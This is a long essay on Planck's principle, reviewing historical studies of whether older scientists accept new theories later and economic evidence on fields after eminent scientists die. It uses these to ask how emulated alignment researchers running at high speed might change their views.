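# Intellectual entrenchment over long scientific careers: Planck's principle and emulated alignment researchers

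## Planck's claim and the proposal to run emulated researchers for decades

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific theories prevail mainly because their opponents die and newcomers replace them, and much less because the opponents change their minds. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist who began quantum theory in 1900, and most people know it as the joke that science advances one funeral at a time. The serious worry behind the joke is that experts who spend their whole careers within one framework may form a lasting commitment to it, called entrenchment, and may then adopt a better framework more slowly than the evidence warrants.

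The same worry applies to a proposal by some writers on AI safety to copy the brains of human researchers into software and run the copies much faster than real time. The copies could then experience decades of work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) while only weeks passed outside. Nobody has built such a copy, so any forecast of how its thinking would change over decades relies on evidence from human scientists.

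### The quarrel behind the sentence

Planck's best-known statement of the claim comes from *A Scientific Autobiography*, a short memoir that appeared in English in 1949. He wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs not by convincing its opponents but because they "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". The German original, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, is somewhat less absolute. Planck used the verb "pflegt" to describe a tendency, that a new truth does not *usually* prevail by persuasion. He had hedged in the same way in a lecture in *The Philosophy of Physics* (1936), where he said that innovations rarely win by conversion and that Saul rarely becomes Paul.

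In his memoir, Planck makes the remark at the end of his account of a quarrel over the second law of thermodynamics, before he turns to the radiation measurements that led him to the quantum. In the 1936 lecture, too, he drew the moral from the history of the theory of heat. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) suggested that conservative physicists' resistance to quantum theory may have prompted the remark, but the memoir does not support this.

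The quarrel went back to Planck's doctoral dissertation of 1879. In it he argued that heat conduction is strictly irreversible, meaning that once heat has flowed from a hot body to a cold one, nothing can completely undo the process. A rival school, the energeticists, held that heat passing from a higher to a lower temperature was exactly like a weight sinking to a lower height, so the second law did not need the idea of irreversibility. They even disputed the existence of an absolute zero because, they said, only differences in temperature can be measured, as with height. Planck thought the analogy plainly wrong but could not get a hearing. He recalled in 1936 that the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach had such authority that they were "simply above argument".

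Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory settled the matter. Boltzmann found a quantity, H, that steadily falls in a gas over time. Its negative behaves as entropy does, so the growth of entropy, and therefore irreversibility, follows from the behaviour of the gas. Planck's lecture compares this to shaking two powders in a vessel until they have mixed, at which point the process is over. Towards the end of the century, experiments brought atomism rapid success, and the energeticists lost. Planck called his own part in the struggle superfluous.

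This story is odd evidence for Planck's principle. By Planck's own account, a better theory with experimental support won, and he does not say which energeticists died unpersuaded and which changed their minds. He may also have underestimated his influence. In *Max Planck as Scientist*, Einstein singled out Planck's 1896 polemic against energetics as a masterful short paper that had undoubtedly influenced people working in the area.

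Planck himself came to accept an idea he had resisted. In the 1890s he was indifferent and somewhat hostile to atomism, because he thought the growth of entropy, like the conservation of energy, had no exceptions, while Boltzmann treated it as a law of probability that allowed them. In 1900, at 42, Planck needed a physical meaning for a radiation formula he had more or less guessed, so he took up Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability. He then spent a number of years trying and failing to fit the new constant in his formula, the quantum of action, into classical physics. Some colleagues saw this as close to a tragedy. Planck disagreed, saying he had learned from the failures that atomic problems needed wholly new methods, but he left those methods to Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger. Whether those years count as entrenchment is arguable, but they do show that a scientist can give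 up one framework and then hold on to another.

### Why Kuhn expected newcomers to make revolutions

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, made Planck's sentence about the dispute over heat part of a general theory of science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" to mean the shared theories, methods and model problems within which a scientific community works. In his account, most research is "normal science", which consists of solving puzzles that the paradigm supplies. The researcher is like a chess player who tries out different moves but never tests the rules. If the researcher can't solve a puzzle, the failure reflects on the researcher rather than the paradigm.

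This attitude is often right. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory yielded only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity. Most waited, and in 1750 the mathematician Clairaut showed that astronomers had applied the mathematics incorrectly. A field enters what Kuhn called a crisis only when scientists repeatedly fail to solve important puzzles, and even then, he argued, they do not drop a paradigm until they have another to adopt. They cannot settle the choice by proof, because the two sides disagree about which problems a theory must solve and use the same words in different senses. Kuhn compared the change to a switch in visual perception, which happens all at once or not at all.

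Kuhn thought that the inventors of a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field" they change. They have had little practice under the old rules, so they can more easily see that the rules no longer work. Because this explanation depends on practice rather than age, it also covers a fifty-year-old chemist who moves into biology. In a footnote, Kuhn called the generalisation a cliché that rested on impressions and badly needed systematic study. He complained that the best data of the time, on age and achievement, did not separate fundamental new ideas from other contributions.

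Kuhn took a milder view than Planck of scientists who must accept or reject a paradigm that someone else invented. He noted that Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion and that Lord Kelvin never accepted the electromagnetic theory, and he wrote that older and more experienced scientists may resist indefinitely. But he also thought that most scientists can be persuaded in one way or another, and that conversions come a few at a time until the last holdouts have died. He estimated that few of Antoine Lavoisier's contemporaries took longer than a decade to conclude that his chemistry fitted the facts better than Priestley's. Towards the end of his own career, Kuhn shifted from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*.

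Kuhn thought resistance to a new paradigm could be useful to science. Researchers who trust that the old paradigm will eventually solve its problems push it hard, and so find out exactly where it breaks. A community without stubborn members might abandon good theories at the first anomaly. So to establish entrenchment, one has to show both that a scientist accepted a theory late and that the evidence favoured the theory by then.

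### Three claims in one slogan

The joke about funerals runs together at least three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

(a) *Older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones.* This is a claim about individuals, and testing it requires a list of scientists, their ages, and the date each publicly accepted the new theory. The list has to include people who never accepted it, since leaving them out would hide the resistance at issue. It should also record career age (the years since a scientist's first publication) and how much each person had already published within the old framework. Otherwise we can't separate the effects of age from those of commitment to earlier work. Historians and sociologists have made such lists for several theories.

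(b) *Communities change by replacement and not by conversion.* Replacement means that members leave and newcomers with other views arrive; conversion means that members change their minds. To tell them apart one has to follow the same people through time and count. Suppose, for illustration, a field that stays at 100 scientists with careers of forty years. In any decade about 25 leave and 25 arrive. Support for a new theory climbs in ten years from 10 scientists to 60. Even if every leaver was an opponent and every newcomer a supporter, replacement accounts for only 25 of the 50 extra supporters, and conversion must account for the other 25. Any less convenient assumption raises the share of conversion. (A fast-growing field is another matter, because newcomers can swamp the veterans before anybody retires.)

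By the same arithmetic, quantum theory is weak support for Planck's principle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1962 that the theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance. Little more than a quarter of the scientists in a field of steady size would be replaced in that time. Bryan Kam quotes the passage in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) and compares it with Kuhn's older cases, in which Copernicus made few converts for almost a century and Newton's work took more than fifty years to gain general acceptance. Kam wonders whether Planck's principle used to be true but no longer is. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence of a trend, and Lavoisier's work had already gained acceptance in about a decade in the eighteenth century.

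Counting newcomers can also mislead, because newcomers get their views from other people. Sandwalk's *Only Young Scientists Overthrow Old Concepts?* (2012), a blog post, describes the pattern its author has seen in the biological sciences: well-established investigators promote a new idea, the evidence gradually persuades their colleagues, and the converts then teach it to students. On that account, a young generation is wholly convinced because its teachers were converted earlier. The post offers one person's experience and no data, but the point is a good one, and Planck partly made it himself. Straight after his remark about Saul and Paul, he said that this made the planning of school teaching one of the most important conditions of scientific progress.

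(c) *Eminent scientists hold others back while they live.* This claim is about power, and it can hold even in a field where nobody's opinion ever changes. A leading figure may influence who gets money, posts and space in journals, or may discourage outsiders just by being there. Planck's own grievance was closest to this. He resented the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach, and said that his arguments went unheard because his voice was not powerful enough. The natural test is to compare a field whose leader has died with similar fields whose leaders are still alive. Unexpected deaths make the best test, since a leader may retire because the field has gone stale. Economists have made this comparison in the life sciences.

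None of these claims entails the others. The older members of a field might all accept a new idea, only two years later than the younger ones. Old and young might be equally stubborn, in which case the field would change only through replacement and age would explain none of the resistance. An eminent researcher's death could open a field to outsiders whether or not the researcher's former allies ever changed their minds.

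### Emulated researchers and subjective time

These distinctions matter more when the scientists need not die, as with emulated ones. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was gone. A model trained on a scientist's papers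 would likewise be a simulation, and might reproduce the scientist's published views without whatever would lead the scientist to revise them.

To emulate a person, researchers would record the activity of the living brain, then fix, slice and image it after death to map its connections, and finally fit a computer model to both sets of data. The model would also have to capture how the brain changes with experience, or the emulation could not learn. If all this worked, an emulated researcher would start with the training, habits and opinions the original had when the recording was made, and would go on acquiring more.

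The field was far from being able to emulate a human researcher when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it in September 2025. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, but no method had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike resolution. Simulations approaching the scale of a human brain were only feasibility studies with simplified biophysics.

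Subjective time is time as an emulated person experiences it. If an emulation runs 1,000 times faster than a biological brain, it completes a forty-year career in about 15 calendar days, and could complete twenty-five such careers in one calendar year. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, but even at a speed-up of 100, forty years would take about five months.

Over forty years, nearly all the members of a human field retire or die, and dozens of cohorts of students arrive with no attachment to the old theory. Emulated researchers who did forty years of work in fifteen days would have no such turnover unless somebody deliberately replaced some of them. Without replacements, the group's opinions could shift only if its members changed their minds. Would such researchers stay within the first framework they adopted?

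## Do older scientists accept new theories later?

About half a dozen studies of past theories suggest that older scientists accept new theories later on average, but the delay is modest and appears mainly among the last people to accept a theory. The studies use small samples and different methods of dating acceptance. Plate tectonics was an exception, with older scientists accepting it earlier than younger ones.

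### Ten years after the *Origin of Species*

Darwin expected older naturalists to resist his theory, and in the *Origin of Species* (1859) he wrote that he looked to "young and rising naturalists" to view both sides of the question impartially. In 1978, the philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, published a test of this expectation in *Science*. They traced who in a sample of 67 British scientists came to accept evolution, and when, in the ten years after the book appeared. According to Nintil, a blog that reviewed the research on age and science, 50 of the 67 had accepted it by the end of the ten years. Those 50 averaged 39.6 years old, and the 17 who remained unconvinced averaged 48.1.

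The last holdouts against evolution were on average eight and a half years older than the scientists who accepted it. Among the fifty who accepted it, however, age did not predict how soon they did.

Hull and his colleagues calculated that age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance across their whole sample. That figure is compatible with no effect at all, but also with an effect most people would call noticeable. It therefore does not refute Planck, although people often quote it as if it did. Suppose half the scientists in a field are young and half are old, and that 65 percent of the young accept a theory while 35 percent of the old do. The young are then nearly twice as likely to accept it. Yet age explains only 9 percent of the variation, because the share explained is the square of the correlation, which in this case is the difference between the two rates, 0.30.

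The dates of acceptance are also open to question. Scientists could accept that species evolve without accepting natural selection as the main cause, which many naturalists of the 1860s doubted. Requiring them to accept both would have given some of the fifty a later date, or none. Historians also have to rely on what scientists wrote, sometimes years after they had privately made up their minds.

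Deaths can also bias such a sample, because a scientist can be recorded as still unconvinced after ten years only if he lived that long. An anatomist who died in 1863 at the age of seventy, still opposed to Darwin, would not be counted, and the people who drop out this way are mostly old. If they tended to die unconvinced, a sample of survivors understates the resistance of older scientists. The usual statistical remedy is to count each person for as many years as he lived and estimate his chance of converting in each of those years.

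According to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age* (2023), a 1995 note by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker, *Planck's Principle Revisited*, tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 and found that age had no influence on their acceptance of evolution. Hull studied the same theory in the same decade, so many of the same people are probably in both samples, and it would be a mistake to count this as an independent second case. The difference between "a small effect" and "no effect" is also unsurprising in samples of this size, since Hull's age gap depends on 17 men.

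### Early converts and late converts

The same late-stage pattern appears in eighteenth-century chemistry. The older theory held that burning bodies release a substance, phlogiston; Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen. H. Gilman McCann's *Chemistry Transformed* (1978) compares the frameworks used in French and British scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795 with the ages of their authors. Over the whole period, older authors used the oxygen framework less. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors used the oxygen framework more than older ones only after 1785, in the decade McCann calls the period of "major conversion and consolidation".

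Claude-Louis Berthollet, who was among those who changed sides in 1785, had been a critic of the oxygen theory. He had pointed out that gunpowder burns without air, which was a problem for a theory in which a fire's heat comes from oxygen gas. The Victorian historian William Whewell describes him as already an eminent chemist, and dates his conversion to shortly after Henry Cavendish's synthesis of water had removed some of the strongest objections to the theory.

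McCann also thought that the age of a whole community matters. The average age of French scientists was falling in these years and that of British scientists was rising, and he argued that this slowed the acceptance of the oxygen theory among British scientists of all ages. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence for this, because the countries differed in other ways. According to Whewell, Fourcroy, the theory's most popular lecturer, promoted it in Paris as "La Chimie Française". British chemists could have had reasons to dislike French chemistry that had nothing to do with their age.

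McCann's use of papers as the unit of analysis creates another problem. Prolific authors count for more than others, and an opponent who stops publishing disappears from the figures without having changed his mind. The count also depends on what qualifies as an oxygen paper. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that the switch was slower and less unanimous than most accounts make it, and that it is hard to say which theory fitted the known facts better. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid does not. He attributed the heat of combustion to caloric, a weightless fluid that escapes when a gas condenses, but burning carbon gives off plenty of heat and produces a gas. Cavendish, who knew the experiments as well as anyone, wrote in 1784 that phlogiston explained all phenomena "at least as well" as Lavoisier's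 theory and that he was staying with phlogiston. Many phlogistonists accepted that something from the air combines with a burning body but rejected the rest of Lavoisier's theory, so the date of their conversion depends on how much of the theory the historian thinks they had to accept.

Peter Messeri's study of plate tectonics (1988) is the most careful of the historical tests, and it provides the strongest evidence among them against the simple version of Planck's principle. Most earth scientists had treated the continents as fixed since the nineteenth century, and in the 1920s they were very hostile to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Opinion shifted in 1966 and 1967, when evidence from the sea floor, the magnetism of rocks and earthquakes came together. Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists working on relevant topics in the 1960s and early 1970s,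 and identified the year each began doing research that assumed the crust moves ("mobilist" research). He measured age as career age and controlled for research interests and eminence.

Scientists who had adopted the mobilist programme by 1963 were on average nineteen years older, in career age, than those who had not. The gap was twenty-three years for those who adopted it in 1964. After 1966 the gap narrowed and then reversed, with younger scientists adopting faster.

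Messeri's explanation is risk. Supporting a disreputable theory can lose a scientist a job or a reputation, and a senior person can bear that risk better than a beginner. Once the theory is respectable the risk goes away, and the young, who have less invested in the old programme, adopt it more quickly. This fits McCann's middle-aged pioneers well. Nintil doubts that secure posts generally make people bold, because a tenured professor still has students and junior staff whose careers depend on safe results. The age gaps of nineteen and twenty-three years may also be unreliable, because few people adopted the mobilist programme before 1966. The gaps are therefore averages over a small group, and a few distinguished enthusiasts such as the geologist Harry Hess could have produced much of them.

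Messeri also pointed out that age did not separate the two sides in Planck's own quarrel over heat. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and Boltzmann, whose work helped Planck's side, was fourteen years older.

### Tests from economics, and a pooled estimate

After working with Hull on Darwin, Diamond turned to cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past, which had divided economic historians since about 1960. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond 1980) classified 117 people as cliometricians or not and related the classification to their year of birth. The names apparently came from the 1977 membership directory of the Economic History Association, and Diamond notes that he had no special reason for stopping at the 117th person. Year of birth was statistically significant but again explained less than 10 percent of the variance.

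This test is weaker than the one on Darwin because it has no dates of acceptance. A historian who took up cliometrics in 1960 counts the same as one who took it up in 1975, so the data show who was a cliometrician when the directory came out but not when they became one. Nor can the data separate the effect of age from the effect of having trained before graduate schools taught the necessary statistics. Cliometrics is also as much a set of skills as a theory, so Diamond would have counted someone who approved of it but never learned to do it as a non-cliometrician.

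Diamond also reports an earlier, failed attempt to test the principle on marginal utility, the idea that the value of a good depends on the satisfaction from one more unit of it. He used a list of economists who had accepted the idea, but they were between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared in 1871, so the sample included no old economists who might have resisted it. The sample was also small, the year of acceptance was hard to pin down, and the list left out anyone who never accepted the idea. Diamond also mentions an unpublished 1980 draft by David Levy, which tested the principle on the theory that rising wages drive inflation and found results that went against it.

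Other studies examine a single convert instead of a list. *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (Gorham, 1991) is about James Jeans, the British physicist whose name is on the classical radiation law that Planck's formula replaced. Jeans resisted quantum theory, then accepted it in his mid-thirties. His case shows that a committed opponent can convert, but not how often that happens or whether a man of sixty would have done the same.

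To get a larger sample, the historian Frank Sulloway pooled 28 scientific controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, covering almost four thousand scientists, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius*. Nintil reports that scientists younger than the sample's average age were 1.6 times more likely to support an innovation than those above it. It also reports that supporters and opponents differed in age by 14.6 years on average, and that the most committed on each side differed by almost twice that. These effects are much larger than the Darwin study would suggest.

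They are averages over very different episodes, though. The correlation between age and acceptance ran from −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, which the young favoured much more, to +0.09 for nineteenth-century attempts to refute spontaneous generation by arguing that life needs a special principle (vitalism). Age accounts for 25 percent of the variation in the first case, and the second correlation is indistinguishable from zero. An earlier paper, Sulloway's *Sources of Scientific Innovation* (2009), sorted innovations into types, from radical revolutions such as Darwin's to conservative innovations such as eugenics and vitalism, and concluded that the kind of person who supports an innovation depends heavily on its type. If so, there may be no single age effect for the studies to find. Young scientists may be drawn to a radical theory because it is radical, and a conservative theory would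 lack that appeal, whatever the evidence for either. I don't think the young psychologists who accepted Freud's theory were better judges of evidence than their teachers.

### How much of a shift is conversion

Simple counting can separate conversion from replacement in a whole community. Suppose that the number of scientists who accept a theory rises from 20 to 60 in a community of 100. Over that period, 30 scientists leave, 6 of whom had accepted the theory, and 28 of their 30 successors accept it. Among the 70 who stay, the number of accepters rises from 14 to 32. Conversion therefore accounts for 18 of the 40 added accepters, and replacement for the other 22.

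| Group | Accepters at the start | Accepters at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 who leave and their 30 successors | 6 | 28 | +22 |
| The 70 who stay | 14 | 32 | +18 |
| All 100 | 20 | 60 | +40 |

Replacement contributes 22 points and conversion 18. In general, if a share *r* of the field turns over, the change in acceptance is *r* times the difference in acceptance between newcomers and leavers, plus (1 − *r*) times the change among those who stay. Here that is 0.30 × (0.93 − 0.20) + 0.70 × (0.46 − 0.20), or 0.22 + 0.18. Replacement accounts for more than half of the rise, although less than a third of the field turned over, because nearly all the newcomers accept the theory. If nobody had left and all hundred had converted at the rate of the seventy, acceptance would have reached 46 instead of 60.

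The period should be no longer than the controversy. Over forty years every original member leaves, so the sum counts the entire change as replacement, even if they all changed their minds in the first year.

Hull's figures allow a rough version of the calculation for Darwin. If his 67 scientists represent the people who stayed in the field through the 1860s, about 75 percent of those who stayed accepted evolution. With forty-year careers and steady numbers, a quarter of the field would have turned over in the decade. If nobody accepted evolution at the start and, to favor replacement, every newcomer accepted it by the end, then replacement accounts for 25 percentage points of the shift and conversion for 56, or roughly 70 percent of the total.

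Replacement explains even less of the shift to plate tectonics. The physicist James Trefil writes that earth scientists abandoned the fixed earth for the new picture in less than five years. About one scientist in eight would leave a steady field in that time, so replacement could account for at most 12 or 13 percentage points of the shift. If the count starts with Wegener in the 1920s, replacement looks decisive, because most of his original opponents had retired by 1966. Trefil would answer that the theory that won was not Wegener's, since Wegener had no workable mechanism for moving continents and some of his claims were false.

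### Mercier's case and the theories that lost

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks Planck was wrong. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, Mercier (2014) argues that scientists adopt new theories quickly as long as the theories are well supported. He thinks sixteenth-century scholars were right to hesitate over Copernicus, whose model fitted the data little better than its rivals and didn't explain why nobody feels the earth move. Scholars promptly accepted the model once Kepler and Galileo had dealt with such problems. Newton's theory of light contradicted centuries of belief, yet a short article with few experiments persuaded many readers when Newton had little authority. After he published the experiments in full in the *Opticks* thirty years later, most natural philosophers accepted the theory within a few years. Mercier also cites Lavoisier, Darwin and plate tectonics,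 and adds that Planck himself convinced most of his peers as well as the new generation.

The evidence above supports Mercier, at least for Darwin and plate tectonics, but his argument has a gap. He expects fast conversion when a theory has good support, and where conversion was slow he concludes that the support was not yet good. Testing this requires a judgement of the evidence that doesn't depend on how people reacted to it. Such judgements exist for two of his examples, and they don't fit his claim very well. Chang finds no clear advantage for Lavoisier's theory at the time when chemists are supposed to have flocked to it. The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the plate tectonics revolution, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that earth scientists adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it. He and his colleagues set aside, for the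 time being, a few major observations that seemed to contradict it. It was reasonable of them to weigh what fitted against what did not. But because the theory had not yet been demonstrated, it is hard to call a geologist who held out until 1970 unreasonable, or to treat fast conversion as proof of a strong argument.

All the theories Mercier studied were eventually accepted, as were nearly all the others in these tests, and this skews the evidence in two ways. If senior scientists ever suppressed a good theory completely, it would not appear on a list of successful revolutions, so the tests cannot detect the worst kind of resistance. Some resistance is also useful, as Kuhn argued, and the tests cannot show whether young scientists are more open to good ideas in particular or just to new ones. Diamond looked at this in 1988 using polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists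 in the 1960s and turned out to be a product of contamination. According to Nintil, he found that young scientists were no more likely to accept it than old ones. That is mildly reassuring about the young, but it is one case, and Sulloway's result for Freud points the other way.

### Accepting a theory and working on it

The tests do not all measure the same thing. Hull looked at whether a scientist agreed that species evolve, while Messeri and Diamond looked at whether a person was doing the new kind of research. A scientist can agree with a theory and go on working as before, so age could affect the two differently. Nintil's reviewer suspects that older scientists are not especially late to accept that a central belief has been overturned, but may be slow to notice that a method they have never used would help them.

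Biomedical research offers some support for this. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya used the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to find out whose papers build on recent ideas. Nintil puts the share of such papers at about 22 percent for researchers just starting out and 15 percent for those forty years into a career. The difference is real but modest, and the teams most likely to try out new ideas had a young first author and an experienced last author. However, the study did not measure whether researchers accepted new theories, and an older researcher may believe in a new technique but leave students to use it.

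The historical method has become harder to apply in recent decades, which may be one reason newer tests are less direct. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) tests Planck's principle on the topics of novels. Its introduction explains that scientific articles now come from large teams, so it is no longer easy to tell which member or age group contributed what. Novelists still mostly work alone. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies the deep learning revolution in machine learning and argues for an amended principle, in which incumbents' position and influence cause more of the inertia than their age. Sulloway's pooled data give some reason for caution about this, since in most of his controversies eminence made no difference to who adopted early.

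*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a large survey from June 2026 in which scientists rated research ideas that AI systems had generated for them. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, whether seniority was measured by citations, publications or academic age. The effect of academic age was tiny. The coefficient on its logarithm was −0.04, so by that estimate a scientist forty years into a career would score only about 0.08 lower than one five years in. Declining an AI's suggestion is also very different from rejecting a theory, and senior scientists may have more ideas of their own to pursue. Scientists of all ages in the survey strongly preferred ideas that resembled their own earlier work.

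## What happens to a field when an eminent researcher dies

The studies of past theories tracked when individual scientists accepted a new idea, so they could not show whether an eminent scientist holds back other people's work. The best evidence on that comes from the deaths of leading life scientists. After such a death, the scientist's former collaborators publish less in the dead scientist's subfields, while other researchers publish more there, and their additional papers are unusually likely to become highly cited.

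The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, reached this result by comparing subfields that lost a leader with similar subfields that did not. They accepted that earlier tests had found little evidence that established scientists are slow to take up revolutionary theories. They argued that scientists lose so much by ignoring a revolution that individuals can do little to stop it. Ordinary research produces fewer self-evident truths, so a leader's standing may have more influence over which ideas scientists accept.

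### From 452 deaths to 34,218 subfields

The sample starts with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5 percent of the relevant workforce. They counted as "stars" if they had attracted a great deal of funding or citations, held many patents, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences or of Medicine, or won one of several prestigious awards. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still publishing or holding grants. Azoulay and colleagues call these deaths premature, meaning only that the scientists were still active. The median age at death was 61, and the oldest was 91. Those who died had published an average of 138 papers and received an average of $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research.

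Azoulay and colleagues then defined each star's field without using citations or collaborations, since a death might change both. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. For each one, they found the most closely related papers with an algorithm from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The algorithm uses the words of titles and abstracts, and subject headings that professional indexers assign. Each resulting set of papers was treated as a separate subfield.

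Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers between 1998 and 2002. One of them, on how budding yeast forms spores, defines a subfield of 72 related papers. Only 22 of the 72 cite Herskowitz's paper, so a subfield defined by citations would have included different papers. The 452 stars accounted for 3,076 subfields. Each contained about 76 papers by the time the star died, so a subfield here is more like a research question than a discipline.

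For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star of similar age. The yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The same algorithm built subfields around the matched papers, giving 31,142 comparison subfields belonging to 5,809 living scientists.

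The method, difference-in-differences, estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The regression does this for all the subfields at once:

E[y_it] = exp(β₀ + β₁ · AFTER_it + β₂ · AFTER_it × LOST_i + f(AGE_it) + δ_t + γ_i)

The outcome y_it is the number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t*. AFTER is 1 in the years after the death and 0 before it, and each comparison subfield uses the death date of the affected subfield it is matched to. LOST is 1 only for subfields whose star died. The term γ_i controls for anything permanent about a subfield, such as a need for expensive equipment, δ_t for the general growth of publishing, and f(AGE) for the tendency of topics to grow and then fade. β₁ measures any shift that both groups share around the date of the death, and β₂ measures the change specific to subfields that lost their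 star. Because the model is exponential, a β₂ of 0.082 means an increase of e^0.082 − 1, or about 8.6 percent.

### Collaborators publish less and others publish more

Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 percent after the death, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. These counts exclude the star's own papers, so the fall does not simply reflect the loss of one productive author. Total output rose by about 5.2 percent, but the margin of error ranges from a small fall to a rise of 11 percent.

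The other two figures imply a small rise in the total. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers in these subfields, and other researchers the remaining 89 percent. Weighting each change by its share gives 0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6, or about 5 percent.

In an alternative regression on raw counts, other researchers published about 0.41 more papers per subfield each year after an eminent researcher's death, and collaborators published about 0.15 fewer. Because the gain was nearly three times the loss, the collaborators' decline does not seem to largely offset the additional output by others, although Azoulay and colleagues write that it does. The gain was small in absolute terms, at roughly one extra paper per subfield every two and a half years.

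The 8.6 percent is a gain relative to the comparison subfields. In the raw figures, activity in both groups peaks about two years before the death and then declines, partly because the algorithm gathers papers around source papers from those years. Subfields that lost their star declined more slowly. If other researchers' papers fell from 100 a year to 70 in the comparison subfields and from 100 to 76 in the affected ones, the regression would estimate a gain of 8.6 percent.

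Both effects kept growing for years after the death, and the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before it. Grants changed in the same way as papers, with the number of NIH awards supporting other researchers' papers rising by about 12 percent and the number supporting collaborators' papers falling by about 23 percent.

The division between collaborators and others is imperfect, because Azoulay and colleagues could identify only authors on the faculty of American medical schools or with NIH funding. A former coauthor in Germany or at a drug company would count as a non-collaborator. If such coauthors also published less after the death, the gain among actual non-collaborators was larger than 8.6 percent.

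### Highly cited papers by newcomers

The gain among non-collaborators was concentrated in papers that were later highly cited. The economists ranked every paper by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year and ran the regression separately for each citation band.

| Long-run citation rank | Average papers per affected subfield at the time of death | Coefficient (β₂) | Change after the death |
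|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 6.7 | −0.028 | −3% |
| Second quarter | 13.4 | 0.008 | +1% |
| Third quarter | 20.0 | 0.031 | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 21.3 | 0.125 | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 5.1 | 0.232 | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | 1.3 | 0.320 | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three bands are indistinguishable from zero. The 38 percent increase in the top band amounts to about half a paper, because the average subfield had only 1.3 such papers. If the mix of papers before the death is a guide, more than half of the additional papers were between the 75th and 95th percentiles. Citations also measure attention, and a paper can attract a lot of attention without being right.

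The additional papers were about the same problems the star had worked on. Papers that the algorithm scored as close to the star's own work increased by 9.5 percent, while the increase in more distant papers was too small to distinguish from zero. But the additional papers drew on a different literature. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14 percent, while papers that cited at least one earlier paper from it did not increase. Papers that did not cite the star rose by about 16 percent, twice as much as papers that did. The additional papers also tended to cite recent work.

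Most of the additional papers after a star's death were by scientists new to the subfield. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin were surprised that the star's established competitors did not take over. In their online appendix, they sorted non-collaborators by the share of their earlier work that fell within any of the star's subfields. Papers by scientists with no earlier work there increased by 12 percent, and papers by those with a little increased by 10 percent. Papers by scientists who had devoted more than about 6 percent of their earlier output to those subfields did not detectably increase.

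These newcomers were mainly established scientists from other fields, rather than the new generation that Planck had expected to grow up familiar with the new truth. Scientists publishing their first paper of any kind wrote only about 1 percent of the papers in these subfields, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to show a change in their output. Kuhn remarked that the inventors of a paradigm are either very young or very new to the field. The newcomers here were new to the field, although they did not invent paradigms.

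Azoulay and colleagues checked this with an index of disruption, which measures the degree to which later papers cite a work without citing the earlier work it built on. The index runs from −1, for papers that consolidate earlier work, to 1, for papers that displace it. After a death, the number of papers at either extreme did not change, and all of the increase came from papers in between. They concluded that the newcomers brought new ideas without necessarily replacing the old ones. A subfield could therefore change direction without any of its researchers having to give up a theory.

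### Sudden deaths and other checks

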